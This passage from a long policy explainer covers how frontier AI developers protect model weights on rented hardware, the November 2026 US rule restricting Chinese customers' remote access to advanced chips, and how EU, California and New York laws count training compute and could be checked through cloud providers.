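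5. The chips decrypt the weights there. An administrator who tries to copy that memory gets encrypted data or nothing.

Nvidia first offered this protection on the H100 GPU, mainly for work that fits on one GPU or one server. Blackwell added encryption for the links between GPUs, and Nvidia describes its Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first system to protect an entire rack, including its main processors. By that description, the GB200 racks on which OpenAI trained Astra were not fully protected as whole racks, while the Vera Rubin racks that Oracle expects at Shackelford could be. A large training run uses many racks, so the developer must also encrypt the traffic between them.

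Amazon's Trainium servers use its own Nitro system, and Google announced in November 2025 that it could run its Gemini models on TPUs in a sealed environment that its own engineers can't access. But confidential computing requires the developer to trust the chip's designer. When OpenAI uses Nvidia GPUs at Oracle, that designer is not the host. Google and Amazon, however, design the TPUs and Trainium chips that Anthropic uses in their clouds, so Anthropic has to rely on each host's assurance that its weights are protected from that host.

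The encryption seems to slow inference only modestly. Published tests on H100s have mostly found slowdowns below 10% for language models, and close to zero for large ones, because the encryption mainly delays data entering and leaving the chip. Training moves much more data between chips and could slow down more. Even a 5% slowdown would add about $41 million to the cost of the $820 million run in the earlier example. Engineers would also find it harder to trace faults on machines they can't freely inspect.

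Confidential computing also has known weaknesses. Attackers may find errors in the chip's built-in software or infer secrets from timing and power use. In 2025 academic teams defeated the technique on server processors by placing a cheap device between the processor and its memory. One team extracted signing keys, which would let an attacker make an unprotected machine pass attestation. Chipmakers generally exclude such physical attacks from their guarantees, but a host has physical access to every machine. The technique therefore protects much better against a curious administrator than against a determined host.

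Anthropic is still developing its plans in this area. Its goals from February included a possible study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development (*Previous goals*, 2026). The two projects it chose in April were a small-scale test of extreme security practices and a way to verify which weights produced an output. Verification can reveal that someone has altered or replaced a model, but it can't prevent anyone from copying it. Anthropic is also recruiting engineers to build attestation systems for bare-metal machines, according to another job advertisement, *Platform Hardware Security*.

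### What encryption hides from the host

Encryption that stops a host from stealing weights also stops it from inspecting what its customer trains, even when the host has a good reason or a court order. Without the encryption, an administrator with enough access might read the customer's code, look at the training data or test a saved model for dangerous abilities.

The host can still estimate a run's FLOP from chip counts and running times, and can disconnect the machines. It can also measure the traffic between servers, and regular bursts in that traffic may reveal a training run even when the contents are encrypted. But the host would find it much harder to tell whether the customer was training a chatbot or a model for designing pathogens.

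Developers have a commercial reason to accept this loss of visibility, since some of their hosts are competitors. Attestation might restore some visibility, because a chip could send its signed statement to an independent inspector as well as to the developer. The inspector would learn which approved program was running without getting the weights, but would first need to know what that program does.

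### One guarded site or several suppliers

A single well-guarded site has clear advantages for protecting weights. The developer has fewer copies and fewer people to watch, and it can afford better guards, cameras and inspections than it could at twenty sites. It may also be able to cut the site off from the internet. In May 2026 Anthropic was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon, though it had put little work into the matching physical security.

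A developer that relies on one site loses the extra capacity, bargaining power and resilience that several suppliers provide. But it can't undo the theft of its weights the way it can recover from an outage.

A developer could therefore keep unreleased models at one or two closely guarded sites and send only finished models to its other suppliers. This would protect a new model during the months when competitors would most like to have it. But the developer could no longer spread reinforcement learning across several hosts, and it would still need strong protection wherever it serves a released model, especially one like Fable 5.

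## The US rule of November 2026 on chips rented through datacenters abroad

OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing mainly because they need it sooner than they could build it. Chinese developers also rent because US export controls restrict which chips they can buy. Since October 2022, companies have needed a license from the US Commerce Department to ship the most advanced AI chips to China, but a datacenter company in Thailand or Indonesia could generally still rent the same chips to a developer in Beijing. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts such rentals above a certain size. It relies on chip suppliers and datacenter operators to identify their customers and count the chips those customers can use.

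### Why renting was allowed

The gap came from how US law defines an export. In January 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer who sends data to a server abroad and gets results back never receives the chip, so on this view there is no export.

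The Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022, and revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls also cover chips for a company outside China if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The bureau has since reminded exporters of this, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports. A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore therefore couldn't buy the chips without a license, but the developer could rent them from a Singaporean company it didn't own.

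Even before the rule, the legality of these rentals was open to some argument. If a datacenter company buys several thousand chips to serve a single Chinese tenant, it has arguably bought them "for" that tenant. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of such earlier arrangements. The government may therefore regard some past rentals as violations.

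### Moonshot's search for chips

The best-documented case is Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models. In a July 2026 post, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes the post. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation. Acquiring the servers without a license would have broken the export rules, but renting chips in Thailand was probably legal under the bureau's old view.

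Moonshot later approached European neoclouds. US law did not then stop cloud providers from selling computing to Chinese companies, as Hess (2026) noted in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

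Moonshot AI had also arranged to use Nvidia Blackwell chips at a datacenter in Indonesia for $150 million. It dropped that deal within days of the new rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the roughly $33,000 per chip per year that OpenAI will pay Oracle, $150 million would rent about 4,500 chips for a year. At 40% utilization, 4,500 GB200-class chips would do about 1.4×10^26 FLOP in a year. The contract's actual price and length could be quite different, but this was enough capacity for serious training.

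Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot might exaggerate the harm to win sympathy or understate it to reassure investors, but a doubling suggests that foreign sites provide a large part of its computing.

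There seems to be no reliable public total for what Chinese developers rent abroad. One indication of the scale is the reported $12 billion in AI chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington for its links to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that some of those chips may have gone to China itself. Such shipments would be smuggling, which the old controls already banned. Moonshot AI allegedly rented 32 servers inside China, according to documents described in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). That arrangement would also be smuggling, but Moonshot disputes the documents.

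### Earlier attempts

The Commerce Department first tried to deal with remote users in January 2024, when it proposed a know-your-customer rule. US cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, but the rule would not have stopped the training. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule, and President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

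In the fall of 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* let foreign datacenters apply for approval as trusted customers. Approved datacenters could get chips faster, without a separate license for each shipment. The conditions of approval could include security requirements, inspections by US officials and a limit on computing for countries of concern, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

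The diffusion rule of January 2025 was much broader. It required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). It made exceptions for close allies and trusted companies, and limited how much computing could go to most other countries. Some approved companies could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power in certain countries, according to conditions published by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

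The diffusion rule had to cover the same division of roles as at Abilene. In its published answers, the Bureau of Industry and Security recognized that different companies might own the datacenter, guard it, own the chips, secure the software and use the computing. It wanted the owner of the chips to submit the application.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, but it formally withdrew most of it only in November 2026. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud access (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*).

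### Who needs a license

The text of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. Its main clause, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a license when all of these conditions hold:

1. A company exports advanced AI chips or servers, sends them on from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
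2. It has "knowledge" that a datacenter will use them to give a customer direct or indirect access to a "significant" volume of computing.
3. The customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or a country in the bureau's Country Group D:5.

Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and, for this purpose, Hong Kong. The restriction applies to datacenters in any foreign country, although Johnson describes it as applying to datacenters in Group D:5 countries. It depends on where the customer is based. It covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company but not the Shanghai office of a US company.

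The supplier is responsible for getting a license. When Nvidia or a server maker ships chips to a Malaysian datacenter, it must ask who will use them. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by avoiding the question. Under the rule, suppliers and datacenters are also expected to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

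A datacenter that already has its chips can also need a license. If it bought them for European customers and later wants to rent a significant volume to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or another party responsible for the change must apply first. The bureau thus regulates the rental without declaring that renting is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without completely overturning it.

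The bureau will consider license applications case by case. The rule also makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as those choosing products for an online shop or videos for a social network. An operator can check most of the rule's conditions from its customer records and a count of chips, even if the customer encrypts everything it runs. To rely on this exception, however, the operator has to know what the customer is computing, which is much harder to verify.

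### How much computing is "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For the GB200-class chips in the earlier examples:

- 2,500 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 40,000 TPP per chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips

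The rule applies only above the threshold, so a Chinese customer could use 300 of these chips, slightly more than four of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, without triggering it. For the slower H100, the limit is about 760 chips.

TPP measures hardware speed, whereas some safety laws are based on a training run's total FLOP. At 40% utilization, 300 GB200-class chips would do 2.6×10^22 FLOP a day and take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A cluster at the threshold is therefore far too small for a frontier training run, but large enough for experiments, fine-tuning or serving a model to many customers.

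### Does the rule add up several rentals?

The rule adds up capacity within one datacenter and across "linked" datacenters, but apparently not across separate providers. Morrison Foerster describes linked datacenters as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Neither that description nor the bureau's summary mentions adding up all the capacity a Chinese company rents worldwide.

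Suppose a Chinese developer rents 250 GB200-class chips at each of four datacenters in countries outside the group of five discussed below. Each rental is 10 million TPP, and the four together are 40 million, more than three times the threshold.

| Arrangement | What counts toward the threshold | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Four providers with separate sites | 10 million at each site | No |
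| One provider with four unconnected sites | 10 million at each site | No |
| One provider whose four sites work as one system | 40 million | Yes |
| Four providers whose sites the developer connects with its own software | 10 million or 40 million, depending on whether the sites are "linked" | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the sites in the last arrangement are linked, because the definition of linked sites includes "digital links". A developer could use a method like DiLoCo to train one model at all four sites over ordinary internet connections. The sites would share a workload, but the four providers would not be running their facilities as a unified whole and might not know about one another. On the more natural reading, the sites are not linked, because the test is how the providers have arranged their facilities. The bureau could still argue that the developer split the order to avoid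 a license, since the export regulations separately prohibit evasion.

It is also unclear whether the rule adds together the computing that different Chinese customers rent at the same site. If a second Chinese company rented 100 chips at one of the four datacenters, the two companies together would have 14 million TPP there. The bureau's text refers to computing for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, so a cautious operator would probably count both companies' computing together.

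Splitting a training run across many datacenters is a poor way to train a frontier model. At 300 chips per site, a developer would need 334 unlinked datacenters to match the 100,000 GPUs that OpenAI used for Astra. It would have to manage hundreds of contracts, and the finished model would be worse. Inference and generating attempts for reinforcement learning are much easier to split. The rule is therefore likely to restrict large pre-training runs more than the other work Moonshot wanted foreign chips for.

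### The five countries and the exception for US companies

A second part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these five countries. The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The requirement is based on destination, so it applies even if the datacenter has no Chinese customers.

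The rule doesn't apply to chips for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States, provided the company that exports or transfers the chips submits certain reports to the bureau. Microsoft could thus equip its own datacenter in Malaysia without a license for that destination, while a Malaysian competitor would need one.

The exception is harder to apply when several companies share a site. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers US-headquartered "ultimate consignees or end users". Oracle and OpenAI are both American, but if OpenAI rents chips from a Malaysian neocloud instead of Oracle, coverage could depend on which company the bureau treats as the end user. This uncertainty may give US developers a reason to choose a US operator.

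The exception also covers only the destination, so a US company in Malaysia still needs a license under the main clause to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer. Operators can't avoid that clause by building the chips into foreign-made servers, because the controls apply however small the share of US content is.

### When each part applies

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | The license requirements take effect for new shipments, transfers and changes of use |
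| December 19, 2026 | A 30-day allowance ends for some shipments that were already on their way |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | Datacenters that already provided significant computing to Chinese customers must have a license to continue |

The February deadline falls 90 days after the rule took effect. An operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions", which might mean it can't buy Nvidia's next generation of chips. That would seriously threaten a neocloud, because its customers would soon want newer hardware. It would matter less to an operator that planned to run its current chips until they wore out.

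### Stargate UAE and the foreign sites of US developers

The November rule does little to limit US developers' own computing abroad. The largest overseas project announced for OpenAI is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The partners announced it in May 2025 and expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. G42, an Emirati AI company, was to build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it, and Nvidia was to supply the chips.

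*Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the ability to get and use competitive chips as a critical factor for a foreign datacenter project. The US government used that dependence to set conditions. Under a wider agreement with the United States, the UAE promised to fund datacenters there at least as large as those it was getting, and to bring its rules against diversion of US technology closer to American ones. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements.

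At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would use about 88 megawatts, less than half of the planned first phase. The US government could therefore see how well the Emirati side kept its promises before approving the rest. The detailed license terms are not public, so it is unclear whether they require reports on what customers train or only on where the chips are and who can use them.

Both UAE and US law would apply at the site. The UAE has direct authority over the land, the power supply and the people who work there, and its police could enter the building. US export law would still cover the chips, so G42 could not freely move them to another country or hand them to a new user. US courts and agencies could also order OpenAI and Oracle, as American companies, to produce records or stop a computing job. If the two governments gave conflicting orders, the staff in Abu Dhabi would be under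 more immediate pressure from the Emirati government.

US inspectors would need the consent of the UAE and the operator to enter the site. A license can make that consent a condition of delivery, as the 2024 program for trusted datacenters could. An inspection can confirm that 35,000 chips are still in their racks. Inspectors would also need the operator's records to find out who had used the chips and for how long.

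The November rule would require a license if G42 rented more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company. But if OpenAI trained its next model in Abu Dhabi, the rule wouldn't limit the size of the run or require OpenAI to report it. The exception for US companies in the five added countries doesn't cover the UAE, where the chips need a license whoever receives them.

### Objections to the rule

Lawyers have criticized how the government made the rule as well as its content. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The government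 also put the rule into effect before inviting comments, citing its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Advance notice would have given Chinese developers time to sign contracts and suppliers time to ship. But the bureau will now have to interpret definitions that it did not write and that industry could not comment on before they took effect.

The compliance costs will fall mainly on datacenter operators and chip suppliers. A company that connects its sites to balance work between them may have to check every Chinese customer at every site, or pay to keep some capacity separate. Smaller neoclouds have fewer lawyers and less spare capacity to set aside. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites. A higher threshold would spare more operators but make it easier to stay under the limit by splitting computing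 among unlinked datacenters. At 120 million TPP, a Chinese developer could match Astra's cluster with 34 unlinked datacenters instead of 334.

Enforcement depends on operators being honest and able to work out who controls their customers. A Chinese developer could rent through a local company with no obvious ties to China. The rule covers indirect access, so this would be illegal above the threshold, but someone would have to discover the connection. To put pressure on countries as well as companies, Commerce says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements for chips. That gives governments in Southeast Asia a reason to do some of the checking themselves, although they may resent policing contracts that are legal under their own laws.

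Supporters see the rule as overdue. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would close "dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years". Moonshot's decision to abandon its Indonesian deal is early evidence that the rule can deter a large contract without an inspection or a court case, but it doesn't show how well the rule works against a customer that hides its identity.

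The November rule regulates exports and transfers abroad, so it leaves a large gap in the United States itself: it doesn't cover a chip that Nvidia sells to a datacenter in Texas. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department under both Biden and Trump has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in American datacenters. US authorities could inspect or shut down such a site far more easily than one in Thailand, but they may not know which site to inspect unless another law requires operators to report their Chinese customers.

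## Laws that count training computation

The November export rule counts the chips a customer can use. Safety laws in the European Union, California and New York instead count the operations used to train one model, and place the duties on the company that develops it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, also covered the owners of large clusters and the cloud providers that hosted foreign customers.

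| Rule | Threshold | What it measures | Who must report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | All computing that adds to one model's abilities | Developer | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | One model's original training run and later changes | Developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Same models as in California | Developer | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
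| 2023 US order: models | 10^26 operations | One model's training | Developer | Revoked |
| 2023 US order: clusters | 10^20 operations per second | Peak speed of the machines at one site | Whoever acquires, builds or holds the cluster | Revoked |
| 2023 US order: foreign customers | 10^26 operations, on a cluster above 10^20 per second | One model trained at one site | Cloud provider | Never took effect |

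### What the EU adds up

In the AI Act, "provider" means a company that develops a model and offers it in Europe. The provider of GPT-6 Astra in EU documents is therefore OpenAI, not Oracle, which ran the training cluster.

If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", roughly a danger of serious harm across the European market. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the weights secure. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply while the European Commission considers the argument. The threshold is low by current standards. The cluster of 100,000 GB200-class chips in the earlier example would pass it in about 28 hours.

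Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should count all computing that contributes to a model's abilities, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps ten, the computing for all 100 counts. The same reasoning seems to cover attempts generated during reinforcement learning, including those the developer discards. Safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate scoring models don't count. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

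A developer can't lower its total training computation by dividing the work. Computing that a contractor does on the developer's behalf counts toward the same model. If the developer trains copies in several places and averages their weights, as in DiLoCo, it must add the computing used for every copy. The location of the machines doesn't matter either, because the duties follow from offering the model in the EU.

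The guidelines describe two ways to calculate the total. One starts from the hardware, like the earlier conversion from chips to FLOP. The other uses the rule of about six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with a trillion parameters, all of them active for every token, and 25 trillion tokens of training text gives:

- 6 × 10^12 × (2.5×10^13) = 1.5×10^26 FLOP

This second method doesn't require any records from the companies that own the chips.

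With the hardware method, a developer that uses several kinds of chip may average their peak speeds. Suppose that half of 200,000 chips peak at 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second and run at 40% utilization, while the other half peak at 10^15 and run at 60%. Multiplying the number of chips by their average peak speed and average utilization gives 1.75×10^20 FLOP per second. Calculating each group separately and adding the results gives the correct figure, 1.6×10^20. The error of about 9% is within the 30% that the guidelines allow. All operations count equally, whatever their number format.

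Developers should estimate the total before a large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, state the figure to two significant digits and explain how they reached it. The guidelines don't call for naming hosts or breaking the figure down by site. But the 30% margin is too small to cover leaving out a major supplier's share. A developer that left out one of three equal shares of a 1.5×10^26 run would report 10^26, and the true total would be 50% higher.

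These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, though models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products. They apparently did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure but doesn't seem to have done so.

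### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The law covers a developer once it starts training such a model (Mayer Brown, 2025). The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Steptoe, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*).

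California's list omits synthetic data, so a model could have a different total there than in the EU. For example, a developer might use 8×10^25 FLOP for pre-training at one cloud provider, 10^25 for reinforcement learning at a second and 2×10^25 for generating synthetic data at a third. The total is 1.1×10^26 by the Commission's method and 9×10^25 on a narrow reading of SB 53, just below that law's threshold. A California court might read "training" more broadly. If not, the difference would matter to developers that produce synthetic data on a large scale. They could easily place that work with another supplier, because it is a form of inference.

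New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. The original version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. At OpenAI's estimated rate with Oracle, 10^26 FLOP on GB200-class chips would cost about $106 million, so the two thresholds nearly coincided. The same number of chip-hours would cost about $147 million at SpaceX's rate. A developer could therefore have changed whether the law covered a model by renting from a different supplier.

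The final version, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, drops the cost test and adopts California's definition of the models it covers. It still differs from California's law in a few important ways (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)), including which agency regulates developers. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may write rules for developers. The department also has broad enforcement powers (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

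### Attempts to override the states

Both state laws could lose much of their force if Congress adopts a national standard. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or pressure the states in other ways.

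Members of Congress have since drafted at least two bills that would override state laws directly. A June 2026 House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither had become law by early December. Smith expects the Democrats' midterm victory to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now, though it could lead to a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

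A power to block a model's release would work the same way no matter how many suppliers the developer had used. But it would come too late if the danger arose during training or from a model the developer used only internally.

### The cluster test of 2023

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required reports from developers and also from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Those with clusters had to disclose each cluster's existence, location and computing power. At Abilene, this duty would most naturally have fallen on Oracle, which owns the chips.

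A cluster was large enough to report if its machines were in a single datacenter, had network links of more than 100 gigabits per second and could together reach 10^20 operations per second. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* notes that the number format was unclear. For the GB200-class chips in the earlier examples, the format makes a large difference:

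- In 16-bit arithmetic: 10^20 ÷ (2.5×10^15) = 40,000 chips
- In 8-bit arithmetic: 10^20 ÷ (5×10^15) = 20,000 chips

The test used peak speed, so an owner would have had to report even an idle cluster. The government would have learned where someone could train a frontier model, but not who was training one there.

The order also called for the planned reports on foreign cloud customers, which Biden described to Congress in *House Document 118-75*. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, a model was reportable only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a single-site cluster above the 10^20 limit. A training run that a foreign developer divided among clusters below that limit would therefore not have been reportable.

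In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners. It raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and kept the two computing thresholds. The bureau had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

### A run divided among three hosts

Suppose a developer trains one model with 1.5×10^26 FLOP and divides the work equally among three cloud providers. Each supplies 5×10^25. The run lasts 90 days, and each host sets aside a cluster of GB200-class chips that works at 40% utilization. The peak speed of each cluster is then:

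- 90 days = 7.8×10^6 seconds
- 5×10^25 ÷ (7.8×10^6) = 6.4×10^18 FLOP per second in use
- 6.4×10^18 ÷ 0.40 = 1.6×10^19 FLOP per second at peak, or about 6,400 chips

| Test | Figure to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's total above 10^26 (California, New York) | 1.5×10^26 | Crossed |
| Any one host's share above 10^26 (hypothetical) | 5×10^25 | Not crossed at any host |
| Developer's total above 10^25 (EU) | 1.5×10^26 | Crossed 15 times over |
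| Any one host's share above 10^25 (hypothetical) | 5×10^25 | Crossed at all three |
| Any one cluster above 10^20 FLOP per second (2023 order) | 1.6×10^19 | Not crossed at any host |

A threshold of 10^26 for hosts would miss this run because no single host supplies that much computation. A threshold of 10^25 would cover it, and the developer would then have to split the run among at least 15 hosts to avoid the threshold. Few companies could find that many suppliers with enough chips. The lower threshold would also cover many more customers, including some whose models are far behind the frontier.

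The cluster test would have failed even if the developer had kept the whole run at one site, because the cluster would have needed only about 19,300 chips, less than half of the limit. By training for longer on fewer chips, a developer could pass 10^26 without ever using a reportable cluster. In practice, a host might have run the job on 6,400 chips of a much larger cluster. The host would then have had to report the cluster because of its size, but the report wouldn't have revealed that this run was using part of it.

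The thresholds that apply to developers are therefore the only ones of these that a developer can't avoid, on paper, by splitting a training run among providers. They depend on the developer to add up the computation used at each provider and report the total honestly.

### Who can check the total

Each of the three hosts could estimate its own 5×10^25 FLOP but couldn't tell from that figure whether it had hosted a third of a large run or all of a smaller one. Combining the hosts' records would help but wouldn't produce the legal total. Suppose each host recorded 10^26 FLOP of work for this developer over the 90 days, half for the run and half for serving customers and testing ideas. The three records would add up to 3×10^26 FLOP, twice the correct figure. The jobs would still have to be sorted by model and purpose, and only the developer reliably has that information.

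Neither the AI Act nor the two state laws appears to require a host to disclose how much computing a customer used for training, or to combine its records with those of other hosts. Google, Microsoft and SpaceX have duties under these laws as developers of their own models, but hosting a competitor's training run doesn't add to those duties. Hosts that pooled their records voluntarily might breach their customers' confidentiality terms. Because hosts compete with one another, their lawyers would probably also worry about antitrust law.

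An employee could still reveal a false total. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report dangers, according to Mayer Brown. An engineer at a company that only hosts the training run would have to rely on more general whistleblower law, and would probably know only that company's share of the computation.

### What regulators can demand

The European Commission has the widest powers, nearly all of which apply to the developer. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online text current to July 2026, lets it request any information it needs to assess whether a model's developer is complying with the Act. It could presumably ask for usage logs and invoices from every cloud provider and compare them with the reported total. Under *Article 101*, a developer that refuses or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever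 is higher.

Article 91 doesn't mention the companies that host a model, so the European Commission can't use it to make Oracle or Amazon hand over records about a customer. Hosts may volunteer information, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the Commission's procedures, provides for voluntary documents and protects the business secrets in them.

The same regulation allows the Commission to demand access to a model's weights and to the infrastructure that hosts it. The developer must make sure that no technical "or other constraints" seriously hinder the evaluation. A developer with several hosts may therefore need each one to agree in advance to admit the Commission's experts. This access is for testing what a model can do, though it might also let experts examine records on the same systems.

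In an emergency, the Commission can order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the European market, before it opens formal proceedings. The developer would lose sales in Europe but could still run a cluster in Texas. The Commission may also lack the staff to use these powers often. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism within Europe that the Commission is enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

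California's regulators will probably know less about the computing behind a model. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't appear to require them to report a model's total FLOP, so the state may learn that a developer considers itself covered but not how far it exceeds the threshold or which suppliers it used. In New York, developers will have to file disclosures from January, according to Davis Polk. The state's new office could perhaps use its rulemaking power to ask for training totals by supplier, though the figures would come from the developers themselves.

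## Proposals for checking training through providers and inspectors

Laws on training computation rely on totals that developers calculate themselves. Researchers have proposed checking those totals through the companies that host the chips, the chips themselves, satellite images, international inspectors, or evaluators working inside the developer. A developer's use of several suppliers seriously weakens some of these checks and barely affects others.

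### Cloud providers as a checkpoint

Few companies operate clusters big enough for frontier training, and each knows who is paying for the chips and is able to switch the chips off. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government make sure these companies check their customers. The government would set a computing threshold that covered frontier developers but exempted most others, and would adjust it over time. It would tell providers which records to keep and which high-risk customers to report. It would also need its own expertise to run the scheme, and agreements with other countries to keep it working in the long term. The Commerce Department's unfinished rule of January 2024 adopted part of this idea, but only for foreign customers.

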